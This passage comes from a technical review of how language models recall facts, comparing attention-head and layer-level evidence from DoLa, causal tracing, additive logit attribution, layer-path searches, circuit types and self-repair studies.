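where $q$ is the token's probability at that layer. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability are eligible, since otherwise a nonsense word that rose from almost nothing to slightly more could win. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 50% and "Olympia" 40%, and the earlier layer gives them 50% and 10%. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 and 4. If no other token is eligible, the new probabilities are 20% for "Seattle" and 80% for "Olympia", so the model's answer changes from wrong to right.

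Chuang and colleagues motivated this by inspecting LLaMA-7B. When the model was about to write a name or date, such as "Wole Soyinka" or "1986", its predictions kept changing through the last few layers, whereas for words like "the", or words copied from the question, they barely changed after the middle layers. On TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that often draw false answers from people and models, DoLa raised the share of questions on which LLaMA-7B ranked the true answer first from 25.6% to 32.2%. A more lenient score, the share of probability assigned to true answers, rose from 40.6% to 63.8%.

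Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They first corrected the scoring. The original evaluation had treated $F$ as a log-probability without applying the softmax, which can favour or penalise answers because of their length. With the softmax, the lenient score for LLaMA-7B rose to 52% instead of 64%, still a substantial gain. Few other models benefited:

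| Model | True answer first, without → with DoLa | Share of probability on true answers, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% → 32% | 41% → 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 37% → 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 49% → 49% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32% → 32% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 58% → 51% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 63% → 46% |

These are the best results from a search over the method's settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures. Da Silva and colleagues instead found that the layer pattern DoLa relies on does not appear in all models. In many models, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers both stayed low until the same layer, then rose together. Contrasting that layer with an earlier one favours both answers and does little to separate them. They used saved checkpoints of OLMo to test whether a second stage of pretraining causes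 the pattern, but it was already present early in the first stage.

This result undermines the idea that late layers generally favour the truth, but it is still consistent with the idea that they settle the answer. If both candidates appear only near the end, the choice between them presumably becomes visible there too. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a compatible pattern, in which early layers promote common words as rough guesses and later layers replace them with words that fit the context, including recalled facts.

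None of this shows that late layers store the fact. The probability of "Olympia" would also rise late if recall began in MLP blocks at the subject, because attention delivers the answer to the final token only in the late layers. Chuang and colleagues describe these layers as injecting factual knowledge, but the probabilities at the final token would look the same if the layers were only delivering it.

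Interventions can separate these possibilities better than reading probabilities can. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) tested four models of seven to eight billion parameters on facts that change over time. For example, the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has the answer "Real Madrid", while the same prompt for 2020 has the answer "Juventus". Patching the residual stream at the subject's last token from one year's run into the other's raised the score of the first year's club and lowered the score of the second year's, while the scores of clubs from other years changed little. The effect peaked in the middle layers, as the first claim predicts.

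They also found a second route, in which the final token attends to the year directly and MLP blocks in the upper layers turn that signal into a preference for the right club. Most prompts used both routes. Late layers, including their MLP blocks, therefore help to choose the answer here. These prompts name a year and have several answers that were true at different times, so they may need more selection in the late layers than "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" does.

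### What a test of several layers can detect

The best argument for working with layers is that a layer-level intervention captures joint effects that tests of single heads miss. If many components each supply part of an answer, restoring one of them may have no measurable effect, so a researcher who tests them one by one could find no location. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP block had a negligible effect, while restoring ten consecutive blocks had a large one.

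Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, measured how large the difference can be. They studied LLaDA-8B, a model of the kind that fills in hidden words, and replaced the subject with the model's own mask token instead of adding noise. On their scale, 0 means that a restoration did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the answer's probability:

| What the experiment restores | Effect |
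|---|---|
| Any single MLP block | at most about 0.03 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.24 |
| MLP blocks in layers 1–8 together | 0.78 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLP blocks in layers 1–8 | 0.94 |

If the effects of the eight MLP blocks simply added up, their total would be at most about 0.24, but their measured combined effect was more than three times that. A ranking of single blocks would have put layer 0 attention far ahead and made the MLP blocks look unimportant, even though they restore much more of the answer as a group.

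This argument supports groups of layers more than single layers as the unit. The effect of one MLP block is as easy to miss as that of one head, and both Meng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues needed a run of blocks to see it. Layer boundaries also have no special role in these results, since the group that worked in LLaDA-8B included attention from one layer and MLP blocks from eight others.

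The approach cannot identify which layers or heads within a window produce the effect. A peak for layers 13 to 22 could reflect equal contributions from all ten layers, or large contributions from two layers that need some support from the others. In GPT-2 XL, a window of ten attention layers contains 250 heads, and restoring them all together gives a single number that doesn't show whether three heads matter or two hundred.

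Windows can even suggest a location that closer tests do not support. Using a sliding window of ten layers, Guo and colleagues saw two peaks at the subject's tokens in LLaDA-8B, in layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. They concluded that the second peak was an artefact of adding up many small, redundant contributions, and that those layers pass the fact along without retrieving it again. Testing single layers could not alone have shown this, because the MLP blocks in the first peak were just as weak individually. But restoring only that early group of blocks recovered almost the whole answer.

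This problem is worse when a layer contains more parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block contains many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) notes that patching the whole block can restore a fact without showing whether one expert or the whole selected set was responsible. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the experts themselves.

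Niwa and colleagues had to take the same step with attention. They had found that the subject's stream carried the right club for the year, but not how that information reached the final token. They selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed, compared with when only the year changed, and removed only what those heads carried from the subject's last token. On facts held out from the selection, these heads supported the right answer. The researchers knew from the layer-level result which position and depth to examine, but they needed to study the heads to explain how the model used the information there.

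## The view that many components share the work

Some researchers think that many components contribute to each recalled fact, so its recall is not located in any single head or layer. Niwa and colleagues needed evidence from both layers and heads, as these researchers would expect.

This view rests mainly on two papers. One studies the prompt's final token, where attention heads and MLP blocks write the answer. The other studies the subject's tokens, where successive layers build the representation that heads later read.

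### Partial answers that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the final token. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations and ran them mostly through Pythia-2.8b. They argue that the model recalls facts additively. By this they mean that several components each directly raise the right answer's logit, that these components differ in which other tokens they raise, and that their sum favours the right answer even if some of them alone would favour a different token.

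Their toy example is a model that checks whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 8 and 9 each score −0.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, even though neither part tests for divisibility by 6 on its own.

To look for this pattern in a real model, Chughtai and colleagues extended direct logit attribution. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so its push towards "France" splits in the same way:

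$$\text{attribution}(h) = \sum_{j} A_{ij}^{h}\, x_j\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h} \cdot (u_{\text{France}} - \bar{u})$$

Here $i$ is the final position, $j$ runs over the tokens up to that point, and $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding vector of the vocabulary. A head is a subject head if the subject's tokens supply more than ten times as much of this push as the relation's tokens, on average over the prompts for one relation. It is a relation head if the relation's tokens supply more than ten times as much as the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise. The MLP blocks at the final token make up a fourth group.

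For the prompt "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", components from the four groups raise quite different words:

| Component | Words it raises most |
|---|---|
| Subject head L17H2 | Paris, France, London |
| Leading relation head | territory, countries, country, England (France is 11th) |
| Mixed head L23H22 | France, French, Paris |
| Mixed head L26H8 | French, Paris, France |
| All MLP blocks at the final token | Niger, Burkina Faso, Georgia (France is outside the top 50) |

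The subject head extracts facts about the tower, including some that don't answer the prompt. Subject heads often do this. For example, one that extracts "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name still does so when the prompt is about his country. The relation head and the MLP blocks raise the scores of words that suit "country", largely regardless of which landmark the prompt names. The mixed head L23H22 does both. Of its total contribution of 1.59 to the score for "France", about 1.18 came from the tower's tokens and 0.42 from the relation's.

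"France" gains from both sources and ranks first in the model's output, followed by "Belgium" and "Paris". Each of these two wrong answers fits only half of the prompt, as one would expect if the model adds the two kinds of evidence together.

L23H22 ranks "France" first on its own, so the additive account doesn't require every component to get the answer wrong by itself. Other heads are less reliable. For example, L26H8 strongly promotes French words for the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" for the Colosseum, but for the Taj Mahal it promotes "Paris" most, about a tenth as strongly.

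### How the shares change with the relation

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These figures exclude several components that suppress the answer, and they depend on what the answer is compared with. Chughtai and colleagues measured how far the logit for "France" exceeds the average token's logit. Had they used the difference between the logits for "France" and "Belgium", the relation heads and MLP blocks would have contributed much less, because they raise both logits. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier circuit studies, which measured the logit difference between two names and so missed whatever makes the model predict a name.

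The 30% also covers only what MLP blocks write at the final token, not their earlier work on the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits, one group at a time. They left later components undisturbed so that self-repair could not hide the damage. The table gives the percentage increase in the model's loss, which is higher when the right answer is less probable:

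| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17 | 254 | 346 | 483 |
| is in the country of | 250 | 710 | 375 | 207 |
| has the capital city of | 67 | 206 | 91 | 223 |
| plays in the league called the | 170 | 97 | 186 | 105 |
| is a professor at the university of | 128 | 503 | 79 | 714 |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191 | 11 | 69 | 189 |
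| is a product by the company of | 112 | 578 | 146 | 249 |
| is from the country of | 197 | 235 | 101 | 256 |

Each group is the most damaging one to remove for at least one relation. Removing the relation heads does the most damage for a landmark's country but hardly any for macronutrients. For a person's country, removing the MLP blocks does slightly more damage than removing the relation heads, even though both relations are about countries. The overall shares of 18 to 30% therefore average over relations that depend on the groups very differently. The percentages are best compared within a row, because the starting loss varies from 0.51 to 1.60.

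The groups are also less separate than they appear in the table. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary around mixed heads is fuzzy. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, they found a relation head, L26H6, that raised the score of the right sport for each player while attending only to the relation's tokens. It could do this because information about the player had already moved into the words "plays the sport of". When the researchers stopped those tokens from attending to the player's name, the head went back to raising the scores of the same sports for every player.

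Researchers at Google DeepMind raise a similar doubt about whether the heads contribute independently. They tested Pythia-2.8B on 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The most important head was L16H20, and the next five, including L21H9, got much of their effect from what L16H20 had written at the athlete's last name token. Chughtai and colleagues list both L16H20 and L21H9 as subject heads for sport, and direct logit attribution counts their contributions separately, even though the two heads are partly passing on the same evidence.

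The same study has the best evidence for a single decisive head. The researchers multiplied L16H20's value and output matrices by the unembedding vectors of the three sports to make a simple classifier. It chose the right sport 98% of the time when applied to the residual stream at the athlete's last name token. But the classifier only had to choose among three sports, whereas the model must also determine that the answer should be a sport. The head also depends on several earlier layers. The researchers attribute the lookup mainly to the MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6.

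### Several paths through the layers

Hochman and colleagues asked how many layers that earlier processing requires. Their "lock" operation copies the subject's stream from one layer into all later ones. This shows where processing can stop, but not whether every layer before that point was needed.

For that they used a second operation, "isolate". Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (answer "German"), with "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" (answer "English") as the corrupted prompt. To test whether layers 4 and 8 are enough, they feed Merkel's raw embedding straight into layer 4 and the result straight into layer 8:

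$$\text{stream at the subject} = L_8(L_4(E_{\text{Merkel}}))$$

where $L_4$ and $L_8$ each stand for everything a layer does, attention and MLP block included. The layers before and between these two receive the activations from the Gates prompt. Anything that later tokens read from the bypassed layers therefore concerns Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel.

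Testing every combination of layers would take too long, so Hochman and colleagues searched greedily:

1. Use "lock" to find the layer where processing can stop, which is layer 9 in the example.
2. From the embedding, find the highest layer that the search can jump to without losing the right answer. Jumping to layer 5 gave "English", but jumping to layer 4 gave "German".
3. Repeat from layer 4, where the next successful jump went to layer 8, and continue until the subject needs no more processing.

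The result is a path, meaning a set of layers from which the search could not drop any member. To look for alternatives, they ran the search again without the limit from step 1, which allowed paths to end anywhere in the network. They did this for 2,000 correctly answered prompts per model:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
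| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The path lengths are good evidence against the view that a single layer retrieves the subject's facts. The evidence that the paths have gaps is more mixed. Two thirds of Llama's paths are unbroken runs from the first layer, which is consistent with the view that a block of early layers retrieves the facts. Qwen's paths fit the description "non-contiguous" much better.

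The finished representation of a subject is often not enough for a model to recall a fact. Hochman and colleagues kept this representation in the later layers but replaced the subject's activations in all earlier layers with those of the other subject. Llama then stopped giving the right answer on 44.5% of prompts, and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens must sometimes receive information from the subject before its representation is finished, so this transfer is also spread over several layers.

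The alternative paths differ from the original ones but can share layers with them. Some of their depth comes from the method, since a search that always takes the longest jump will tend to go deeper once the limit is gone. Hochman and colleagues checked the influence of the Gates activations by giving the bypassed layers a copy of the most recent stream on the path instead. Path lengths hardly changed, but the average endpoint of Llama's alternative paths moved from layer 13.9 to layer 17.7. The number of layers a fact needs therefore seems fairly stable, while the position of the alternative layers depends on the intervention.

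Hochman and colleagues also joined the start of an original path to the end of an alternative one, and at least one hybrid path worked for about a third of prompts in each model. If recalling a fact takes several steps and can follow several routes, an edit could succeed at any step the model relies on, whether or not the fact is stored there. They offer this as a reason why the best layer for editing a fact often differs from the layer that localisation methods identify.

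### Necessary, interchangeable or additive

"Distributed" can describe different arrangements. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use terms from logic circuits to distinguish three. In an AND arrangement every part is necessary, so removing one does as much harm as removing two. In an OR arrangement the parts are interchangeable, so removing one does little harm if another remains. In an ADDER arrangement each part contributes its own amount, so each removal adds to the damage. They found all three in GPT-2 small on a task that requires choosing between names, where OR arrangements mostly joined components with the same function and AND arrangements joined components with different functions.

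In these terms, the layers of one Merkel path form an AND, because each is necessary when the layers outside the path are bypassed. The original and alternative paths together look like an OR. The groups of heads and MLP blocks at the final token are closest to an ADDER. Factual recall therefore seems to involve necessary, interchangeable and additive parts at different stages.

The evidence for interchangeable parts is the weakest. Hochman and colleagues counted a path as successful if the correct token remained the model's top prediction. An all-or-nothing test like this can make parts whose effects add up look interchangeable. Suppose five components each add 1 to the lead of "German", and the model still answers "German" whenever the lead is above 2. Any three components are then enough, so ten sets of three pass the test, even though all five contribute in every normal run.

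*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Yavuz tested small models on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (the main character is Simba, and the killer is Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the neurons' values with those from a question about the first step alone. Replacing all 12 often changed the answer to the intermediate one, "Simba". In some of these cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data. Even so, whether parts look interchangeable seems to depend partly on how close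 the model already was to a different answer.

Whether circuits are interchangeable can also depend on what happens to the rest of the network. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that overlap as little as possible, again on a task of choosing between two names. They found two that share only 4.1% of their combined connections. Each was sufficient alone, scoring 100% with everything else switched off. But when they removed either circuit and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing.

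Circuits that differ in structure may still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but those found on rare words generally worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Much of the variation came from the search for circuits, which has to choose among connections that matter little individually.

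### What would count against the view

The clearest counterexample to this view would be a single component that is necessary and sufficient for recalling a fact but not needed for everything else the model does. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) comes closest to showing necessity. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until a model lost 80% of its accuracy on simple facts. This took between 4 and 135 removals in Pythia models, depending on the model and the set of facts. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, removing one head in layer 0 was enough.

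In Qwen2.5, however, several heads share one set of keys and values, so disabling a shared set in the 1.5-billion-parameter model affects six of the layer's twelve heads. In both models, removing a layer 0 head also did more damage than removing any other head on an unrelated name-tracking task, which suggests general damage more than the loss of stored facts. A head can be necessary for recall without performing it, just as a power cable is necessary for a computer to add two numbers but does not do the addition. A necessary head is also compatible with the distributed view if many other components are necessary too.

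Evidence that a single head is sufficient is harder to dismiss. If classifiers built from single heads, like the one for athletes' sports, worked as well on open-ended prompts across many relations, the additive account of the final token would be much weaker. The account of the subject's tokens would still hold, because such a head uses the output of earlier MLP blocks.

Evidence that models don't normally use the alternative paths would weaken the redundancy claim specifically. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models use these deeper layers to process the subject when nobody intervenes, and that the paths could be remnants of training. However, their greedy search may also have missed many working paths. For now, the claim that a fact needs several layers has firmer support than the claim that the model normally has several ways to retrieve it.

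## Why head effects do not add up to the layer's effect

Recall seems to involve some parts that are necessary, some that are interchangeable and some whose effects add, and these differences matter when comparing heads with layers. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the heads' effects sum to the layer's effect when measured by direct logit attribution. Effects measured by ablation or patching often don't sum this way, mainly because of how later components process the heads' outputs.

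### Where the sum is exact

Let $d$ be the difference between the unembedding vectors of "Paris" and "Rome", and let $\sigma$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. At the last position, the direct attribution of attention layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\sum_h a^{\ell,h}\Big)\cdot d \;=\; \sum_h \frac{a^{\ell,h}\cdot d}{\sigma}$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the heads' own attributions. If three heads contribute 2.0, 0.5 and −0.7 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", their layer contributes 1.8. (GPT-2's attention layers also add a bias vector that belongs to no head, so it needs its own term.)

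The equality holds only if $\sigma$ stays fixed. $\sigma$ depends on the size of the final stream, and therefore on every component that wrote to it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result for whole layers and keeps $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run. Recomputing $\sigma$ after removing a head would rescale every other component's contribution.

Ablation measures a head's total effect, because removing a head takes away its direct effect on the final logits and also changes the input to every later component that reads from it. The architecture doesn't require these later changes to add up across heads. Evidence that heads contribute additively to the final logits, such as the additive account of recall, therefore doesn't predict the effect of removing them.

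### Three pairs of heads

To compare the two levels, define the effect of ablating a set of heads $S$ as the fall in logit difference that it causes:

$$E(S) = LD_{\text{intact}} - LD_{S\text{ ablated}}$$

A positive effect means that the heads were helping the right answer. The interaction is whatever the single effects fail to account for:

$$I(S) = E(S) - \sum_{h \in S} E(\{h\})$$

Take a layer with only two heads that matter, A and B. Ablation here means replacing a head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt, and the two heads carry everything relevant that differs between the prompts. The table gives three ways in which they could combine:

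| | Either head suffices | Both heads are needed | The heads oppose each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Ablate B | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Ablate both | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Interaction | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Restore only A in the corrupted run | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Restore only B in the corrupted run | 4 | 0 | −3 |

Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce a layer's whole effect. The intact logit difference is +3, and ablating both heads lowers it to −1. Ablating only one head leaves it at +3, so ablating heads one at a time would reveal no important heads in the layer. Restoring either head in the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −1 to +3, so each head has a recovery of 1. These add up to 2, twice the recovery from restoring the whole layer.

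**Both heads are needed.** Ablating either head removes the full 4 points, so the single effects add up to 8, twice the layer's effect. Restoring one head recovers nothing because the other is still corrupted, so the researcher would see an effect only by restoring both. The layer's effect is 4 in both of these cases and in both directions of patching, so a layer-level experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

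**The heads oppose each other.** If ablating head A lowers the logit difference by 3, ablating head B raises it by 3, and the two do not interact, then ablating the layer has no effect. The head effects add up exactly to the layer's effect, but ablating only the whole layer would miss that both heads matter. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem for circuits. If three heads contribute +3, +3 and −3, the total is 3, so a proposed circuit that contains just one of the helpful heads appears to recover the full effect. They regard this problem as unsolved.

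The restoring rows follow from the ablation rows. Restoring A in a run where both heads are corrupted gives the same state as ablating only B in the clean run, so the gain is

$$R(A) = E(\{A,B\}) - E(\{B\})$$

Suppose a layer's effect is 4 and comes entirely from two heads. Restoring one head alone then has an effect of 4 minus the effect of removing the other. This is 4 − 0 = 4 when either head suffices and 4 − 4 = 0 when both are needed. Removing a head and restoring it give the same score only if the interaction between the heads is zero, so a large difference between the two scores is a sign that the heads' effects will not sum to the layer's.

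Averaging the two scores makes them add up. Each head gets 2, whether one head is enough or both are needed, so the total matches the layer's effect of 4. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, which for larger groups averages a member's contribution over every order in which the members could be added. But it no longer distinguishes interchangeable heads from heads that only work together. The exact calculation also grows quickly, from 4,096 subsets for a layer of 12 heads to about 4.3 billion for a layer of 32.

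### Why heads in one layer interact at all

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none receives another's output. Any interaction between them must arise later, in a component that receives their sum.

A single neuron can make the effects of attention heads non-additive. Suppose heads A and B each write 1 unit along the same direction in the residual stream, and a neuron in the next MLP block adds 4 to the logit difference whenever its input along that direction is at least 1 unit. Either head alone is enough to activate the neuron. If the neuron's threshold is 2 units instead, both heads are necessary, even though neither has changed. If neither head directly affects the answer tokens' logits, direct logit attribution assigns zero to both heads in either case and all 4 points to the MLP block.

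Holding all later components and the normalisation at their original values makes the head effects additive again. Lv and colleagues used a similar method, path patching, to rank heads in GPT-2 small. Their ranking avoids most of the interactions described here, but it ignores whatever later layers do with the heads' outputs.

Interactions of both signs occur in real models. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the AND, OR and ADDER terms, removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. The interaction was negative for AND connections and positive for OR connections. They used their name-choosing task, so the results don't show how common each type is in factual recall.

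Chen and colleagues found that ADDER arrangements contributed much more to the output than the other two types, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add effects up. However, one kind of search found roughly equal numbers of all three types of connection, while another found mostly ADDER connections.

For the label-repeating behaviour in Pythia-1B, the interaction among the four best heads was at least 20 percentage points of recovery. Because this was a restoring experiment, a positive interaction suggests that the heads partly depend on one another, as when two heads are both needed.

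### Later layers that make up for a missing one

Self-repair is the best-studied reason why ablation and direct attribution disagree. McGrath and colleagues found it while studying factual recall in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 CounterFact prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (answer "baseball"). At the final position, they measured the direct effect of each attention layer and MLP block on the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the component's output with its output on other prompts.

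In "The Hydra Effect" (2023), McGrath et al. expected that ablating a layer would change the answer's score more than the layer's direct contribution to that score, since ablation removes the contribution and may also damage later components. For most prompts and layers, ablation had the smaller effect. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the answer's score much more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

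MLP blocks contributed to the repair differently. Several late blocks normally lower the score of the leading answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less after an ablation had weakened that answer. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure, whereas for earlier layers, later attention contributed considerably more.

These two routes can give the same ablation result for opposite reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component that contributes $x$ and a later one that responds to it. With erasure, the later component adds $-x$, so the output is zero with or without the first component. With backup, the later component adds nothing while the first one works and supplies $x$ when the first is ablated, so the output stays at $x$. In both cases the first component's direct effect is $x$ and its ablation effect is zero.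 But its contribution reaches the output in ordinary runs only in the backup case.

Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers had large ablation effects but almost no direct effect, as expected, since later layers use their output. The effect of the last layers was almost entirely direct, because few layers follow them. This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for why models learn backups, as had been suggested earlier.

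McGrath and colleagues ablated entire attention layers, so their result is a problem for layer-level evidence too. Ablating a whole layer instead of a single head avoids missing the effect of two interchangeable heads in that layer, but it doesn't help when the substitute is in a later layer.

### How much repair one head gets

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they ablated single heads, using ordinary text instead of a set of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

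$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-1B and several other models, many late heads showed self-repair when the results were averaged over up to a million tokens, though the repair was usually incomplete.

The effect of ablating a single head also varied from token to token. In Pythia-410M, ablating a head sometimes worsened the prediction by the head's full direct effect, sometimes barely changed it and sometimes improved it. Head L20H14 had substantial direct effects, but they showed no clear relation to the effects of ablating it. Researchers therefore can't correct head-level results by multiplying them by a standard factor. The same head may look essential on one factual prompt and redundant on the next, even if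 its output is the same on both.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which contains no knowledge of any task. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the contributions that remain. With $S$ as the scale before the ablation and $S'$ as the scale after it, the change in the logit is

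$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

when nothing else responds. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the scale shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by just 0.21. A change of 2% in the scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

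The heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B confirm that normalisation can offset part of the effect of ablating a head. This model runs the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel, so no head or MLP block comes after those heads, yet the drop from ablating some of them was still smaller than their direct effect. Only the normalisation could have made up the difference. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication, since they had to cap extreme percentages for individual tokens.

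The rest comes from later heads and MLP neurons. In the last MLP block, a few neurons often accounted for most of the repair, typically by erasing less than they did in the intact run. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most, out of 11,008, made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons responsible changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

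Rushing and Nanda are only mildly concerned about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so they stay near the top of a ranking even when self-repair greatly reduces their measured effects. The risk of missing a head is greater when its importance is borderline, or when the prompts are a narrow set on which repair happens to be complete. Factual prompts built from one template are narrow in this sense.

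### When repair breaks the sum

Head effects can still add up to the layer's effect under self-repair if later components restore a fixed fraction of whatever is missing. Suppose two heads in a layer each have a direct effect of 2, and later components always restore 70% of what is removed. Ablating one head would then have an effect of 0.6, and ablating both would have an effect of 1.2. Ablation would badly understate the direct effects, but by the same proportion for each head and for the layer, so the interaction would be zero.

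Suppose instead that a single later head compensates for ablated heads and can supply at most 2. Ablating either head alone then has no effect, but ablating both has an effect of 2, because the later head makes up only half of the loss. The layer's effect can therefore be measured as 4 by direct attribution, 2 by ablating the layer, or 0 by adding up the single-head ablations.

McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation as approximately linear, which favours the view that it is proportional to the contribution removed. But they fitted that line across prompts, always ablating a full layer, and did not check whether removing half a layer's contribution triggers half the compensation. Rushing and Nanda found that compensation varied between tokens, which makes a fixed proportion unlikely for individual heads.

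Ablation also puts a network into states it may never reach on real text, so some self-repair could be caused by the method itself. Newer work suggests that later layers also offset earlier ones in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens, without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's. The cosine similarity averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 in places. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

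Models acquire this behaviour in training. OLMo 7B did not show it 5% of the way through training but had begun to by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. This again fits the version of repair that preserves addition.

In these models, the direct attribution of a layer or head can include material that the next layer removes. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, so it can't explain why head and layer results disagree in GPT-2 small. Patrawala and colleagues also used general text, in which numbers and dates were among the tokens with the most correction. Facts with dates as answers might therefore be more affected than those with cities as answers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

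### A numerical error that no single head repairs

Few studies measure single heads, groups of heads and whole layers on the same behaviour. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) does so for a well-known error, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. This is an error in comparing numbers, not in recalling a stored fact. It always occurred when the question was in a "Q: … A:" format and never in a plainer format. Sandoval saved activations from runs with the plain format and patched them into runs with the "Q: … A:" format.

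| What the experiment patches, in layer 10 | Share of answers repaired |
|---|---|
| One attention head | 0% |
| Seven even-numbered heads | 0% |
| Any eight even-numbered heads | 100% |
| All 16 odd-numbered heads | 0% |
| All 32 heads | 100% |
| The MLP block | 0% |
| The complete layer | 0% |

Patching the attention of layer 9 or 11 instead also failed. Taken at face value, the effects of the individual heads sum to zero while the whole attention layer has the maximum effect, so a search for the most important head would have found nothing.

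Head effects don't add up to the layer's effect partly because the measure is all-or-nothing, like the test Hochman and colleagues applied to their paths. Suppose the right answer starts 7.5 logits behind and each even-numbered head adds 1. With seven heads it is still half a logit behind, and with eight it is half a logit ahead, so the success rate jumps from 0 to 100% even though the heads don't interact. Sandoval interprets such a jump as a discrete change of computational mode, but showing that would require the logit differences for one to eight heads.

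If any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads succeed and any seven fail, the additive explanation requires the weakest eight to contribute more in total than the strongest seven. All 16 would then have to contribute nearly equal amounts, which would be unusual because most studies find that heads contribute very unequally.

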